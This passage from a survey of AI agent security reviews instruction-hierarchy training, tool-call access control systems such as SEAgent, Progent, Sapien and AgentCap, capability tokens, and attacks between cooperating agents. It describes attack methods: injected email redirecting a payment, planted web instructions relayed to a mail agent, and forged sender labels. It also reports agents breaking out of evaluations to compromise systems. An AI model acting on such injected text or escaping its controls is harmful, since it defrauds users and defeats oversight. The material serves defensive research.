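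These rates do not show how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. Guo and colleagues counted attempts when they paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, before and after hierarchy training. In a third version, a copy of the trained model checked each answer for violations. The model's tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word. The attackers could revise their attempts, and those who broke a given combination of system and task type shared a bounty, usually $510.

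| System | Tasks attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| With hierarchy training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| With training and output check | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.4% chance of success each time would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 170 attempts. Assuming independence overstates the danger somewhat. It implies that attackers would break 19% of tasks in 52 attempts, but they broke 11.7%, perhaps because some tasks were much harder than others. An automated attacker can make more attempts, though. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, its success rate started low and climbed throughout training.

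How well models keep to the ranking also depends on which ranks are in conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on fixed scenarios. On average, the models upheld the system message against the user 84.6% of the time, but the user's request against text in a tool result only 69.6% of the time. Prompt injection through email or web pages attacks this weaker boundary. At this boundary, models resisted unauthorised tool actions and leaks better than attempts to redirect the task or change the answer. In conflicts between system and user, they did worst on rules about which tools they might call, the nearest thing in the benchmark to an operating system permission. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

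### The case for training anyway

Training reduced the share of tasks that human attackers broke by about two thirds, with little effect on the model's other scores. GPT-5-Mini's score on a test of graduate-level science questions stayed at 83%. Its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Part of the training used harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as failure. Leaving this part out made the model slightly more robust but lowered its helpfulness score from 0.77 to 0.61.

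Supporters can also argue that the worst results come from a weaker kind of training. StruQ and MetaSecAlign learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues themselves note that, in earlier work on image recognition, only training that searched for new attacks during training produced real robustness. Guo and colleagues used this method, with an attacking model that probed the current version of the defender at each step and revised its attack before the defender learned from it. The share of injections the model resisted in OpenAI's internal agent test rose from 44% to 100%, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, and on a public benchmark the gain was only from 88% to 91%.

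A third argument is that training covers rules no outside check can express. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message requires a tutor to give hints about a maths problem but not the answer, and the user tries to extract the answer. There is no tool call for an outside check to inspect, and the difference between a hint and an answer depends on meaning. The trained model followed the rule 99% of the time, up from 96%.

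The two camps agree that this training helps but differ over whether to rely on it alone. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) calls it "a key part of safe deployment", and Wallace and colleagues present it as a complement to outside safeguards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the hierarchy as "probabilistic at best" but accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences. Whether training is enough by itself depends on how much harm a failure would do. One failure in a few hundred attempts may be tolerable for a tutor, but not for an assistant that can pay invoices, because an attacker can send a few hundred emails.

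### Privilege as reachable computation

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, define privilege as the computation that a request may reach inside the model. A language model processes its input by multiplying it with large weight matrices. The researchers replace selected matrices W with a product BA of two smaller ones, then keep only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

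W(g) = B_g A_g, for g from 0 to a fixed maximum.

The privilege level is the rank of the matrix, g. Any output that the matrix can produce at level g is also possible at level g + 1, so the levels nest like operating system rings, except that here a higher number means more privilege. A monitor collects signals about the request, an allocator chooses g, and an enforcer reduces the matrices to rank g. Reducing the rank of an ordinary model's matrices badly damages the model, so the researchers first fine-tune it at full rank and at randomly chosen lower ranks.

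The experiments used models with roughly half a billion to one billion parameters. On a task of finding a short string inside a longer one, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored almost 100% at full rank and 78% at the lowest rank. A policy that raised the privilege level g only when the model was uncertain kept accuracy at 90% while using a fifth of the full rank on average. But Llama-3.2-1B still scored at least 96% on all three test tasks at 6% of its full rank, so a low privilege level does not guarantee that a particular ability is gone. To remove chosen abilities, the researchers searched for layers to cut. Some cuts lowered Qwen's accuracy in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects.

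They also compared cutting rank with refusal. They told a model to write a poem instead of answering whether brackets in a string were balanced. At high ranks, a simple classifier could still read the correct answer from the model's internal activations. At rank 64 and below, the classifier could not, and the model also failed when asked normally. In this test, cutting the rank far enough removed an ability that the instruction to refuse had only hidden.

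The paper is inconsistent about how secure this is. It says in one place that repeated querying cannot recover a suppressed ability unless the allocator raises the level, but warns in another that clever prompting or further training might. The allocator is also a weak point because, in the experiments, it set the level from the prompt alone. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore influence the level, which Multics did not allow. The experiments did not include an attacker who tried to exploit this.

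The method could suit a company that wants to give qualified chemists knowledge it withholds from the public. It does not help with the invoice, because the model processes the user's request and the supplier's email together at the same privilege level, and paying the wrong account takes no more computation than paying the right one.

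## Access rules enforced outside the model at each tool call

A harness can check every tool call against rules that an administrator wrote in advance. This is mandatory access control with the model in place of the program. The model proposes calls, but nothing it reads can change the rules.

1. The model outputs a call, for example `pay(7702, 4200)`.
2. Before carrying it out, the harness looks up attributes of the agent, the tool and the data, such as how much damage the tool can do and which sources the agent has read.
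3. Ordinary code applies a fixed rule to those attributes and to the arguments of the call.
4. The harness carries out the call or returns a refusal, which the model reads like any other tool result.

The company in the invoice example could adopt a payment rule that allows `pay` only if the account appears in the finance department's supplier register, which the agent cannot edit. It could also adopt a mail rule that denies `send_email` to outside addresses once the agent has opened an internal file.

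| Proposed call | What the harness finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `pay(1180, 4200)` | Account 1180 is in the register | Allow |
| `pay(7702, 4200)` | Account 7702 is not in the register | Deny |
| `send_email` with the purchase order, to the unfamiliar address | The agent has opened an internal file, and the address is outside the company | Deny |

The payment rule works because the attacker cannot change the supplier's bank details in the register. However, if the supplier really changes banks, the rule will block a legitimate payment until the finance department updates the entry. The mail rule is cruder, since it would also stop the assistant from asking the supplier a question about the order.

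### SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a general version of this check. Its policy syntax is modelled on SELinux, a mandatory access control system for Linux.

Their formal model contains users, agents, tools and databases that agents search for background text. An agent receives user requests, tool results and retrieved text. From these and its context it produces a reply and a set of invocations, which are tool calls or messages to other agents. A round ends when no agent produces another invocation. If T_q is the smallest set of invocations that fulfils the request q, an agent escalates its privilege whenever it issues an invocation τ such that

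τ ∉ T_q.

Arguments count as part of τ, so `pay(7702, 4200)` is an escalation even though the task needs `pay`. The definition describes what a defence should block but gives no way to compute it, because T_q comes from an imaginary oracle that a real harness does not have.

Ji and colleagues derive five attack routes from the model: a malicious user's request, a tool result, a poisoned database, a message from another agent, and a tool call by an untrusted agent. In one demonstration, a user installs a web-search agent whose hidden instructions tell it to ask for the front door to be unlocked. The search agent cannot operate the lock, but its message reaches a smart-lock agent, which opens the door. The smart-lock agent is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

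SEAgent approximates T_q with a graph whose nodes developers label in advance. The graph has an edge from each tool to the agent that receives its result, and from each agent to the tools it calls and the agents it messages.

| Attribute | Applies to | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Tools | Local, external, physical |
| Action | Tools | Read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate, high |
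| Privacy | Tools, databases | General, personal |
| Integrity | Tools, agents, databases | Trusted, unfiltered |

A SEAgent policy combines a path through the graph, a condition on the labels, and a decision to allow, deny or ask the user. The main policy against prompt injection denies a call if a path leads from a tool that returns unfiltered external content to a moderate- or high-sensitivity tool that writes or executes. Other policies stop sensitive personal data from reaching `send_email` and stop unverified databases or agents from triggering sensitive tools. SEAgent checks policies from most to least specific and allows any call that matches none.

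The system's access control is not entirely mandatory. When a policy prompts the user, the user can choose to always allow the pattern, which adds a permanent exception. The policies in the experiments all deny outright, so this matters only if an administrator writes policies that prompt the user.

The main policy would stop the fraudulent payment and probably the legitimate one too. If `read_inbox` has the labels "external" and "unfiltered" and `pay` has high sensitivity, both payments follow the same path and differ only in an argument. Because an attacker can manipulate arguments, Ji and colleagues kept them out of their basic policies. The policy language supports conditions on arguments, though, so an administrator could add an exception for known accounts.

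SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent tests injected tool results, and the researchers extended it with poisoned databases. Without protection, attacks succeeded between 7% and 80% of the time across InjecAgent's categories and 39% of the time on AgentDojo. The perfect score follows almost directly from the design, because the attacks use text from an untrusted source to trigger a sensitive tool, and the policies block that path whatever the text contains, as long as the labels are correct. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The evidence for attacks between agents is a case study, because there was no large benchmark for them.

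Ji and colleagues measured how often the rules interfered with legitimate work on other benchmarks, although AgentDojo would have been the harder test. On API-Bank, a collection of everyday tool tasks, they found no false positives in tasks with one or two tools and a rate of 5.1%, or only two cases, in tasks with three or more. In both cases, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove these false positives but would also give anyone who can edit Wikipedia a route to those tools.

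The policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. Most of the overhead comes from SEAgent's memory, which clears the graph and the agent's context after each user request because an old web search could otherwise block an unrelated request. A language model then selects the earlier entries that the next request needs, and SEAgent restores them with their graph edges. On API-Bank's short tasks, this raised the average time from about 2 seconds to between 3 and 6 seconds. In longer conversations among several agents, it cut token use by 32% to 39%, though that test ran without labels or policy enforcement.

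### Rules for a particular task

SEAgent's policies apply to every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write rules for each request. A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as "allow `pay` when the account is 1180". The harness applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows, whereas SEAgent allows calls by default.

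The model may propose new rules as the agent learns more, but by then it may have read an attacker's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raised this objection to an earlier version of Progent: the critique warned that malicious tool results could lead the model to relax its own restrictions. The current version compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that decides whether one logical formula implies another. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

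A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A person must approve any other change, unless a setting the user chose beforehand allows it. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

The property limits how many calls the agent can make, but a single call may be enough for an attacker. Suppose the first policy allows payments to any account because the user didn't specify one. After reading the altered email, the model proposes to restrict payments to account 7702. The solver accepts the change because it narrows the policy, and Progent would then block the legitimate payment and allow the fraudulent one. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs.

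On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with a setting that approved every policy expansion. The rate was 2.5% when the initial policy never changed, and zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so this review would not interrupt users often.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, object to generating access policies while the agent runs. They had a model generate policies for the same functions several times, at the setting that makes its output most repeatable. The policies had an average similarity of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and were much more consistent in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60).

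CSAgent covers agents that operate a computer through tools, typed commands or the screen. Developers prepare the rules before release, with a model's help, and organize them by function and by the user's likely purpose. For example, an agent clearing temporary files may delete a file only if the file is old enough and in a temporary folder. If the user wants a particular file removed, the request must name the file, and the file must not be critical to the system. While the agent runs, a model reads the user's request and picks the purpose from the prepared list.

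CSAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.2% to 2.0%, and allowed 0.1% and 1.2% of attacks on two other benchmarks. The paper's headline figure, 99.36% of attacks blocked, is based on the geometric mean of these three success rates, which the lowest rate strongly influences. Using the ordinary average, CSAgent blocked 98.9%. It increased running time by 6.8% on average, but by 48% on AgentDojo.

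The loss in completed work was larger. Under attack, the agent's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks fell from 54% to 35%. Gong and colleagues had marked email and web pages as untrusted, and many of the tasks depend on them. Their test also ended a task at the first refusal, whereas a real user could have approved the action. SEAgent's main policy restricts the same kind of flow, so its utility on AgentDojo, for which there is no figure, could well be poor.

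### Four roles between the agent and the machine

Accountants have long required that different people propose and approve a payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or asks for human approval. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is ordinary code with 17 rules. An approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests in which a file changed between approval and execution, or an old approval worked a second time.

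The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 dangerous commands in disguise, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals, and 32 faults that test whether the system fails safely. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised commands that could run. They count every request for human approval as granted, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent approves its own requests.

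| Configuration | Attacks permitted | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that examines the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full set of roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full set of roles and an operating system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

When Jing instead used a prompt that told three commercial models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, the models let through 90% to 100% of a sample of the disguised commands. The sandbox accounts for the last large drop in the table and for all six refusals of normal tasks. For example, the gate's rules allowed writing to the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder.

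The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect, a rate of 7.6%. The two rates match by coincidence. The simulation had also predicted that five of the 94 commands would take effect, but none of them were the five that did. Three of those five deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and stray files had spoiled the result of a fourth. The fifth escaped the sandbox and deleted a file on a different disk volume. In the simulation, a sandbox that blocked writing also blocked deletion, but the real sandbox allowed deletion on other volumes.

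Jing's tests start after the agent has proposed an action and check whether the action is dangerous in itself. They do not cover a permitted action with an argument that a stranger chose, so the 7.7% figure does not show how the system would handle the invoice.

### Who writes the rule for a sentence

Users give an agent its task in a sentence, often a vague one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The harness can either clear the agent's context and derive new permissions, which loses what the agent has learned, or revise the existing ones while untrusted text is still in the context.

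Existing permission systems are too coarse for this. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that a service typically grants access to an operator such as "transfer", even though the task implies only one specific operation, such as transferring $100 to Bob. They propose that a request should authorise only the operations it implies. This works best when the request names the recipient, which the invoice request does not.

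In *Sapien*, a system from Google (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the policy before the agent reads anything. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so instructions injected into an email cannot influence what it writes. The policy specifies permitted sequences of tool calls and can refer to the results of earlier calls. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must read the list of invoices before it pays, the payee must be Acme, and the amount must match the list.

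Such a rule is only as reliable as the record it checks against. In the supplier's case, a similar policy could require the account number to appear in the supplier's email, but 7702 appears there, so it would pass. Checking the finance department's register would be safer, but the user's sentence doesn't mention one.

In a stricter test than most, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controls the agent, then checked whether Sapien's policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. The result therefore doesn't depend on the agent's own resistance, which contributes to figures such as Progent's 1.0%. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks misuse tools the task needs, Sapien's policies ruled out 62% to 85%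 and the simple list 22% to 35%. With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, which is slow for a task of a few steps.

On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, usually that of a message or file the agent wrote. Code can check that a summary goes to Alice, but not that it is faithful. Sapien can ask a second model such questions, but the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool that model.

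Researchers translating written company policies into formal rules have met the same difficulty. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) concludes that the main problem is interpreting and validating the original text, not producing the code. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) has the model fill in a fixed template, which a compiler turns into a policy. This prevents malformed rules, but a well-formed rule can still have the wrong meaning, and tests may miss the mistake. When the developers of an earlier system, Text2NGAC, planted errors in correct policies, their five tests caught only 9.2% of the errors.

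### When a policy matches its instructions

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for a correct translation, called mutual entailment. Let N be the instructions in natural language and P the formal policy. The two must agree on every authorisation decision in every state the system can reach. For all such states s and all actions a,

N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s.

The agent has too much authority if P permits something that N forbids, and it cannot finish legitimate work if P forbids something that N permits. Attack success rates roughly measure the first error, and false denials roughly measure the second.

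No program can check the condition directly, because N often has no definite answer. The request to pay the supplier's invoice, for example, does not specify whether account 7702 is acceptable. A checking program has to choose an interpretation first, so the paper concludes that any automated check will be probabilistic. A second model may catch mistakes in the first model's translation, but it cannot prove the translation correct.

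The paper suggests relaxing the standard and sets out three research problems. The first is to fix the vocabulary before comparing N with P, such as by defining which data count as sensitive or which sites the user trusts. The second is to restrict the form of both texts until the probabilistic check is reliable enough to be useful. The third is to find translation methods with a known limit on how far P can depart from N, and to stay within that limit as the task changes. A fixed vocabulary would help most with the invoice, because the payment rule is easy to write and check once "the supplier's account" is defined as the entry in the register.

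### The semantic gap

A correct rule also needs a place where the system can enforce it. "Do not share customer data" is a rule about meaning, but the harness receives a tool call and the operating system receives bytes to send to a server. Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that conventional systems narrow the gap with layers. For example, the kernel controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies a website receives. Agents have no such layers between a sentence and a tool call.

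The gap between an action and its effect is widest for agents that use a screen. A click at a given position may open a menu or transfer money, so a rule about clicks is useless. CSAgent analyses the app's source code to find out which button is at that position and which function it triggers. For browser agents, Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the messages that the browser sends to the web server. Posting a comment produces a recognisable message however the agent moves the mouse. CSAgent requires access to the source code, and ceLLMate relies on information from the website's developers.

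General-purpose tools cause the same problem. A rule can easily limit `send_money(recipient, amount)`, but `run_python(source)` accepts any program, and Tiffany and colleagues note that rules about arguments cannot check what a program will do. The coding agents whose shell could write to files that their file tool refused to change had this weakness. Many of Jing's disguised commands exploit it too, because Windows accepts several spellings of one file path and a rule that compares text may recognise only some of them. An operating system sandbox resolves the path however it is spelled, but it cannot tell whether the user wanted the file deleted, so an agent needs checks both at the tool call and in the operating system.

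### Whether capable agents will get round the rules

Whatever the access rules are, a sufficiently capable agent may find a flaw in the controls that enforce them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of internal evaluations and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the controls did not mediate every path to the outside.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures show poor implementation of known principles and do not prove that containment is impossible. It adds that explicit rules, even imperfect ones, let people trace a decision to the rule behind it and check the rules against a specification. If they tighten a policy and leave the enforcement unchanged, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked. Training does not guarantee this, because a model that learns to resist one attack may become more vulnerable to another.

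This answers the claim that outside controls cannot work, but they may still get harder to build. The advantages hold only if the harness mediates every path, and a more capable agent is better at finding a path that the harness's designers forgot. The paper concedes that containment is difficult to build and validate, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Even small systems are hard to get right. Jing's had 1,635 lines of Python, and running the benchmark exposed four defects that design reviews had missed.

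## Delegation when many agents work together

When several agents share a job, the harness has to define how their permissions relate and what one agent can get another to do. Privilege rings relate permissions by ranking the agents, but this ranking can fail even with only two agents.

### Two agents that rings cannot rank

Suppose a company lets its payroll agent read salary records and its mail agent email outsiders, but wants neither agent to do both. A ring system can't enforce this, because each ring has all the rights of every higher-numbered ring. If the agents are in different rings, the one in the lower-numbered ring can do both. If they share a ring, both agents can. Adding more rings doesn't help, because the same rule applies to every pair of rings.

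The company needs a partial order, which leaves some pairs without a ranking. It can treat each agent's privilege as the set of things the agent may do, and rank one agent above another only if the first agent's set contains the second's. Two permissions, reading payroll and sending email, give four possible sets. An agent with both permissions ranks above the others and an agent with neither ranks below them, but an agent that can only read payroll and one that can only send email have no order between them. Ten permissions give 1,024 sets, so storing each agent's permissions is easier than numbering the levels.

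Schroeder and Saltzer accepted this limit in Multics. In his 1972 MIT thesis, *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility*, Schroeder instead proposed dividing a computation into independent domains of privilege.

### Rings copied into software

Some recent software copies CPU privilege rings. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced an open-source package with "execution rings inspired by CPU privilege levels". Its Rust library, *agentmesh 4.0.0*, is a public preview and has four levels: Admin (all tools), Standard (a configurable set of tools), Restricted (reading and approved writes) and Sandboxed (no external access).

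In the project's draft specification, Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), each agent has a trust score from 0 to 1 that determines its ring. The ring required for an action depends on how easily the action can be undone.

| Ring | Agents assigned to it | Actions that require it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; a human engineer must approve each use | Administration |
| 1 | Score above 0.95, with consensus | Irreversible changes |
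| 2 | Score above 0.60 | Reversible changes |
| 3 | All others | Reading |

The ring scheme protects data from irreversible damage but does little to keep it secret. Code allows an action if the agent's ring number is no higher than the number the action requires. Sending an email requires ring 1 because it can't be undone, while reading payroll requires only ring 3, the least trusted ring. Every agent therefore passes the ring check for payroll, including those that can send email. Ring 3 agents have no network or file access by default, which may block some reads, but ring 1 agents have both.

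The toolkit has another mechanism that can express the payroll policy. Microsoft's tutorial *Execution Sandboxing* describes lists of allowed and forbidden tools for each agent as a layer "orthogonal" to the rings. The company could give its two agents different lists, and the ring numbers would add nothing to that part of the policy.

A trust score is also a poor guide to whether an agent is under attack. An agent with a long record of good behaviour can read one poisoned email and immediately act on it with ring 1 authority. The project has not settled on its thresholds. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community site, sets the threshold for ring 1 at 700 points out of 1,000 and for ring 0 at 900. The later specification never grants ring 0 by score.

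Some of the controls are incomplete. According to the specification, the reference implementation records which agents are in quarantine but does not restrict them. In the preview version, requests for a temporary move to a more privileged ring always fail, which is safe because no agent gains privileges that way.

With the right policies loaded, the toolkit blocks forbidden tool calls regardless of what the model has read. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says that the toolkit does not detect a prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, or recognize when allowed actions add up to a harmful one. For example, an agent that may open a confidential personnel document and post to the chat service Slack can post a summary of the document. If a developer forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows every action. The launch announcement made a broader claim, that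 the toolkit addresses the hijacking of an agent's goals by using an intent classifier.

### Permissions as tokens

Capabilities enforce the payroll policy without levels. Saltzer and Schroeder described them in 1975 as unforgeable tickets, and a digital signature can now make them hard to forge. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a signed record that names the agent, whoever granted the permission, the resource and any limits on its use. The payroll agent would hold a token for salary records, and the mail agent would hold one for outside email.

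*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues such tokens one call at a time. The model proposes a call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token, and a gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money is valid for one call within 30 seconds.

An administrator can also forbid an agent from holding certain tokens at the same time, such as those for payroll and outside email. But the rule restricts only tokens, so as described it would let an agent request an email token after its payroll token expires, while the salaries are still in its context. One agent can also read the secret and another send it, which Ji and colleagues call collusion.

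An agent that holds a token may pass on a weaker version to another agent. Let a be the permitted action, r the resource, b the number of calls left, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. The new token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

The gateway checks every link of the chain back to the token that the policy engine issued. These conditions limit how often and for how long the second agent can use the permission, but they don't narrow the resource it covers, for example from all salary records to one month's.

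Macaroons, an older kind of token, can carry restrictions of that sort. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes them as tokens with a chain of caveats, each of which narrows what the token permits. The issuer signs the original token with a secret key, giving a signature s₀. Anyone who adds a caveat cᵢ computes

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ),

where HMAC is a keyed checksum that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The holder passes on only the latest signature. The recipient can add the caveat "July records only", but cannot remove an earlier one, because that would require an earlier signature.

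*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses similar tokens in a broker that checks every tool call. The broker is about 160 lines of Python, small enough for people to analyse thoroughly, as Anderson wanted. It blocked all four attacks in its test: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra privileges and a compromised sub-agent. An ordinary agent runtime blocked none of them, but four scenarios are a limited test.

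AgentCap was tested on larger benchmarks, and with GPT-5.4, none of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo or the 1,054 on InjecAgent succeeded. Across the two models and two benchmarks tested, utility under attack stayed within 4.18 percentage points of that of the unprotected agents. But the attacks in these benchmarks each target one agent, so the evidence for safe delegation comes from scenarios the researchers built themselves.

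Part of that protection comes from checking arguments. AgentCap rejects a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, so it would stop the payment to account 7702 in the invoice example. It would also stop the correct payment to account 1180, unless the administrator had marked a source containing that account number, such as the supplier register, as trusted.

### Requests in prose

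Tokens whose permissions can only be narrowed prevent an agent from delegating more authority than it has. An attacker can bypass the tokens by getting a low-privilege agent to send a request to a high-privilege one.

1. An outsider plants instructions in a web page.
2. A research agent, which has no sensitive tools, reads the page and sends the mail agent a message: the auditors need these figures today, the finance director has approved it, and this is their address.
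3. The mail agent calls `send_email` with its own valid token.
4. The gateway finds the right agent, the right action and an unexpired token, and allows the call.

The mail agent is now a confused deputy, like the smart-lock agent that opened a door in Ji and colleagues' demonstration. The research agent gains no tokens by sending a message, which is consistent with Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's statement that "communication therefore does not imply authority". But it doesn't need any, because the mail agent already has the token the attack requires. An argument check might still catch the attack if it covers the address and the address comes only from untrusted text.

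A system call gives an attacker much less to work with because its few fixed arguments leave nowhere to put an excuse. The message to the mail agent combines a request, data, a reason and a claim of approval in one text, and the receiving model has to work out which is which. Ji and colleagues' formal model represents tool calls with arguments but messages between agents only as text. Restricting messages to fixed types would prevent an attacker from including the false claim of approval, but agents could then tell each other much less.

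Under Hardy's remedy, the research agent would have to attach a token for the action it wants, and the mail agent would use that token instead of its own. The research agent has no such token, so the request would fail. But the mail agent may have messages from several agents in its context, along with its own tokens. If the model chooses which token goes with each call, an attacker can try to influence the choice. A harness could avoid this by handling each request in a fresh context with only the requester's tokens, but the mail agent then couldn't use what it had learned from other requests.

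### What sub-agents inherit

Commercial coding agents do not yet narrow permissions when they delegate. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI can all start sub-agents, and Li and colleagues tested whether those sub-agents could write files outside the project folder. They ran each product five times in each of three permission modes. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent had the same write access there as its parent.

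Giving a sub-agent all of its parent's permissions satisfies the rule in Microsoft's specification that a child must not outrank its parent, but it violates the principle of least privilege. A sub-agent that only has to summarise a web page can still write wherever its parent can. On Unix, a child process also starts with its parent's rights, but a carefully written program gives up the ones it doesn't need before it handles untrusted data.

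When a sub-agent finishes, the harness passes its report to the parent under a label that names the sender. The researchers had a sub-agent include a forged label in its report, naming a different sender. Claude Code indented the report and rewrote the forged label. Gemini CLI wrapped the report in a JSON string, which marks where the text begins and ends. Both methods kept the forged label from passing as the real one. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged below a plain-text label, so the forged label looked the same as a genuine one.

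The experiment did not measure whether the parent model treated the forgery as genuine. None of the three products authenticates the sender. Even a correct label reaches the parent as part of its text input, so it helps only if the model takes it into account.

### Fourteen attack routes through six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how attacks spread through a larger group of agents. Their system used six agents to analyse financial documents: an orchestrator that assigned the work, and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy tried 14 attack routes with 50 malicious texts each. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope.

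One study compared a system protected only by instructions in its prompts with one that had four further defences. In the second system, the harness signed messages between agents, filtered text at each agent's boundary, limited each agent to the tools for its role, and monitored the pattern of messages for anomalies.

| Route of attack | Number of routes | Prompts only | Signing added | All four defences |
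|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results and descriptions | 4 | 43% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Manipulating the orchestrator | 3 | 28% | 18% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the overall success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% is the average of the category rates, weighted by the number of routes in each category. The same calculation gives 3.2% for the defended system, so the reported 4.2% does not match the study's breakdown by category.

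The role limits blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but on their own they lowered the success rate of attacks delivered through tool results only from 43% to 34%. An agent limited to the tools its role requires can still leak data through one of them or pass a false approval to the next agent.

The study is small, with two authors and one test system. It used three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest attack success rate among them for each route. Reporting the highest rate makes the undefended system look worse than a typical one. The defended results may be too favourable, because the researchers refined their attacks against the instructions in the prompts but not against the new defences. Adapting the attacks to each defence, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did, could raise the success rates considerably.

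### What a signature proves

Signing alone cut the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. The receiving agent checks each signature and quarantines unsigned messages. Paul and Nandy credit this with blocking three of the four attack routes: poisoned responses, text that imitates system messages, and requests outside the normal chain of delegation.

Stopping those three routes cannot explain the whole drop. The fourth route floods an agent's context with so much text that the agent's instructions are lost, and it succeeded 28% of the time without the defences. If signing stopped the other three completely but had no effect on flooding, the average of the four would be 7%, more than twice the reported figure.

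Signing may not stop poisoned responses either, because a compromised agent writes the malicious text itself and the system signs it like any other message from that agent. If both flooding and poisoned responses got through at their original rates, the average would be 16%. Perhaps the test inserted some messages from outside the system, without a valid signature, or perhaps some other check removed them.

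A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. If the harness checks signatures, one agent cannot impersonate another, which would solve the problem of the forged sender line in Codex CLI. But a signature does not show whose instructions shaped the text. The research agent's message to the mail agent would carry a valid signature even though instructions on a stranger's web page determined what it said.

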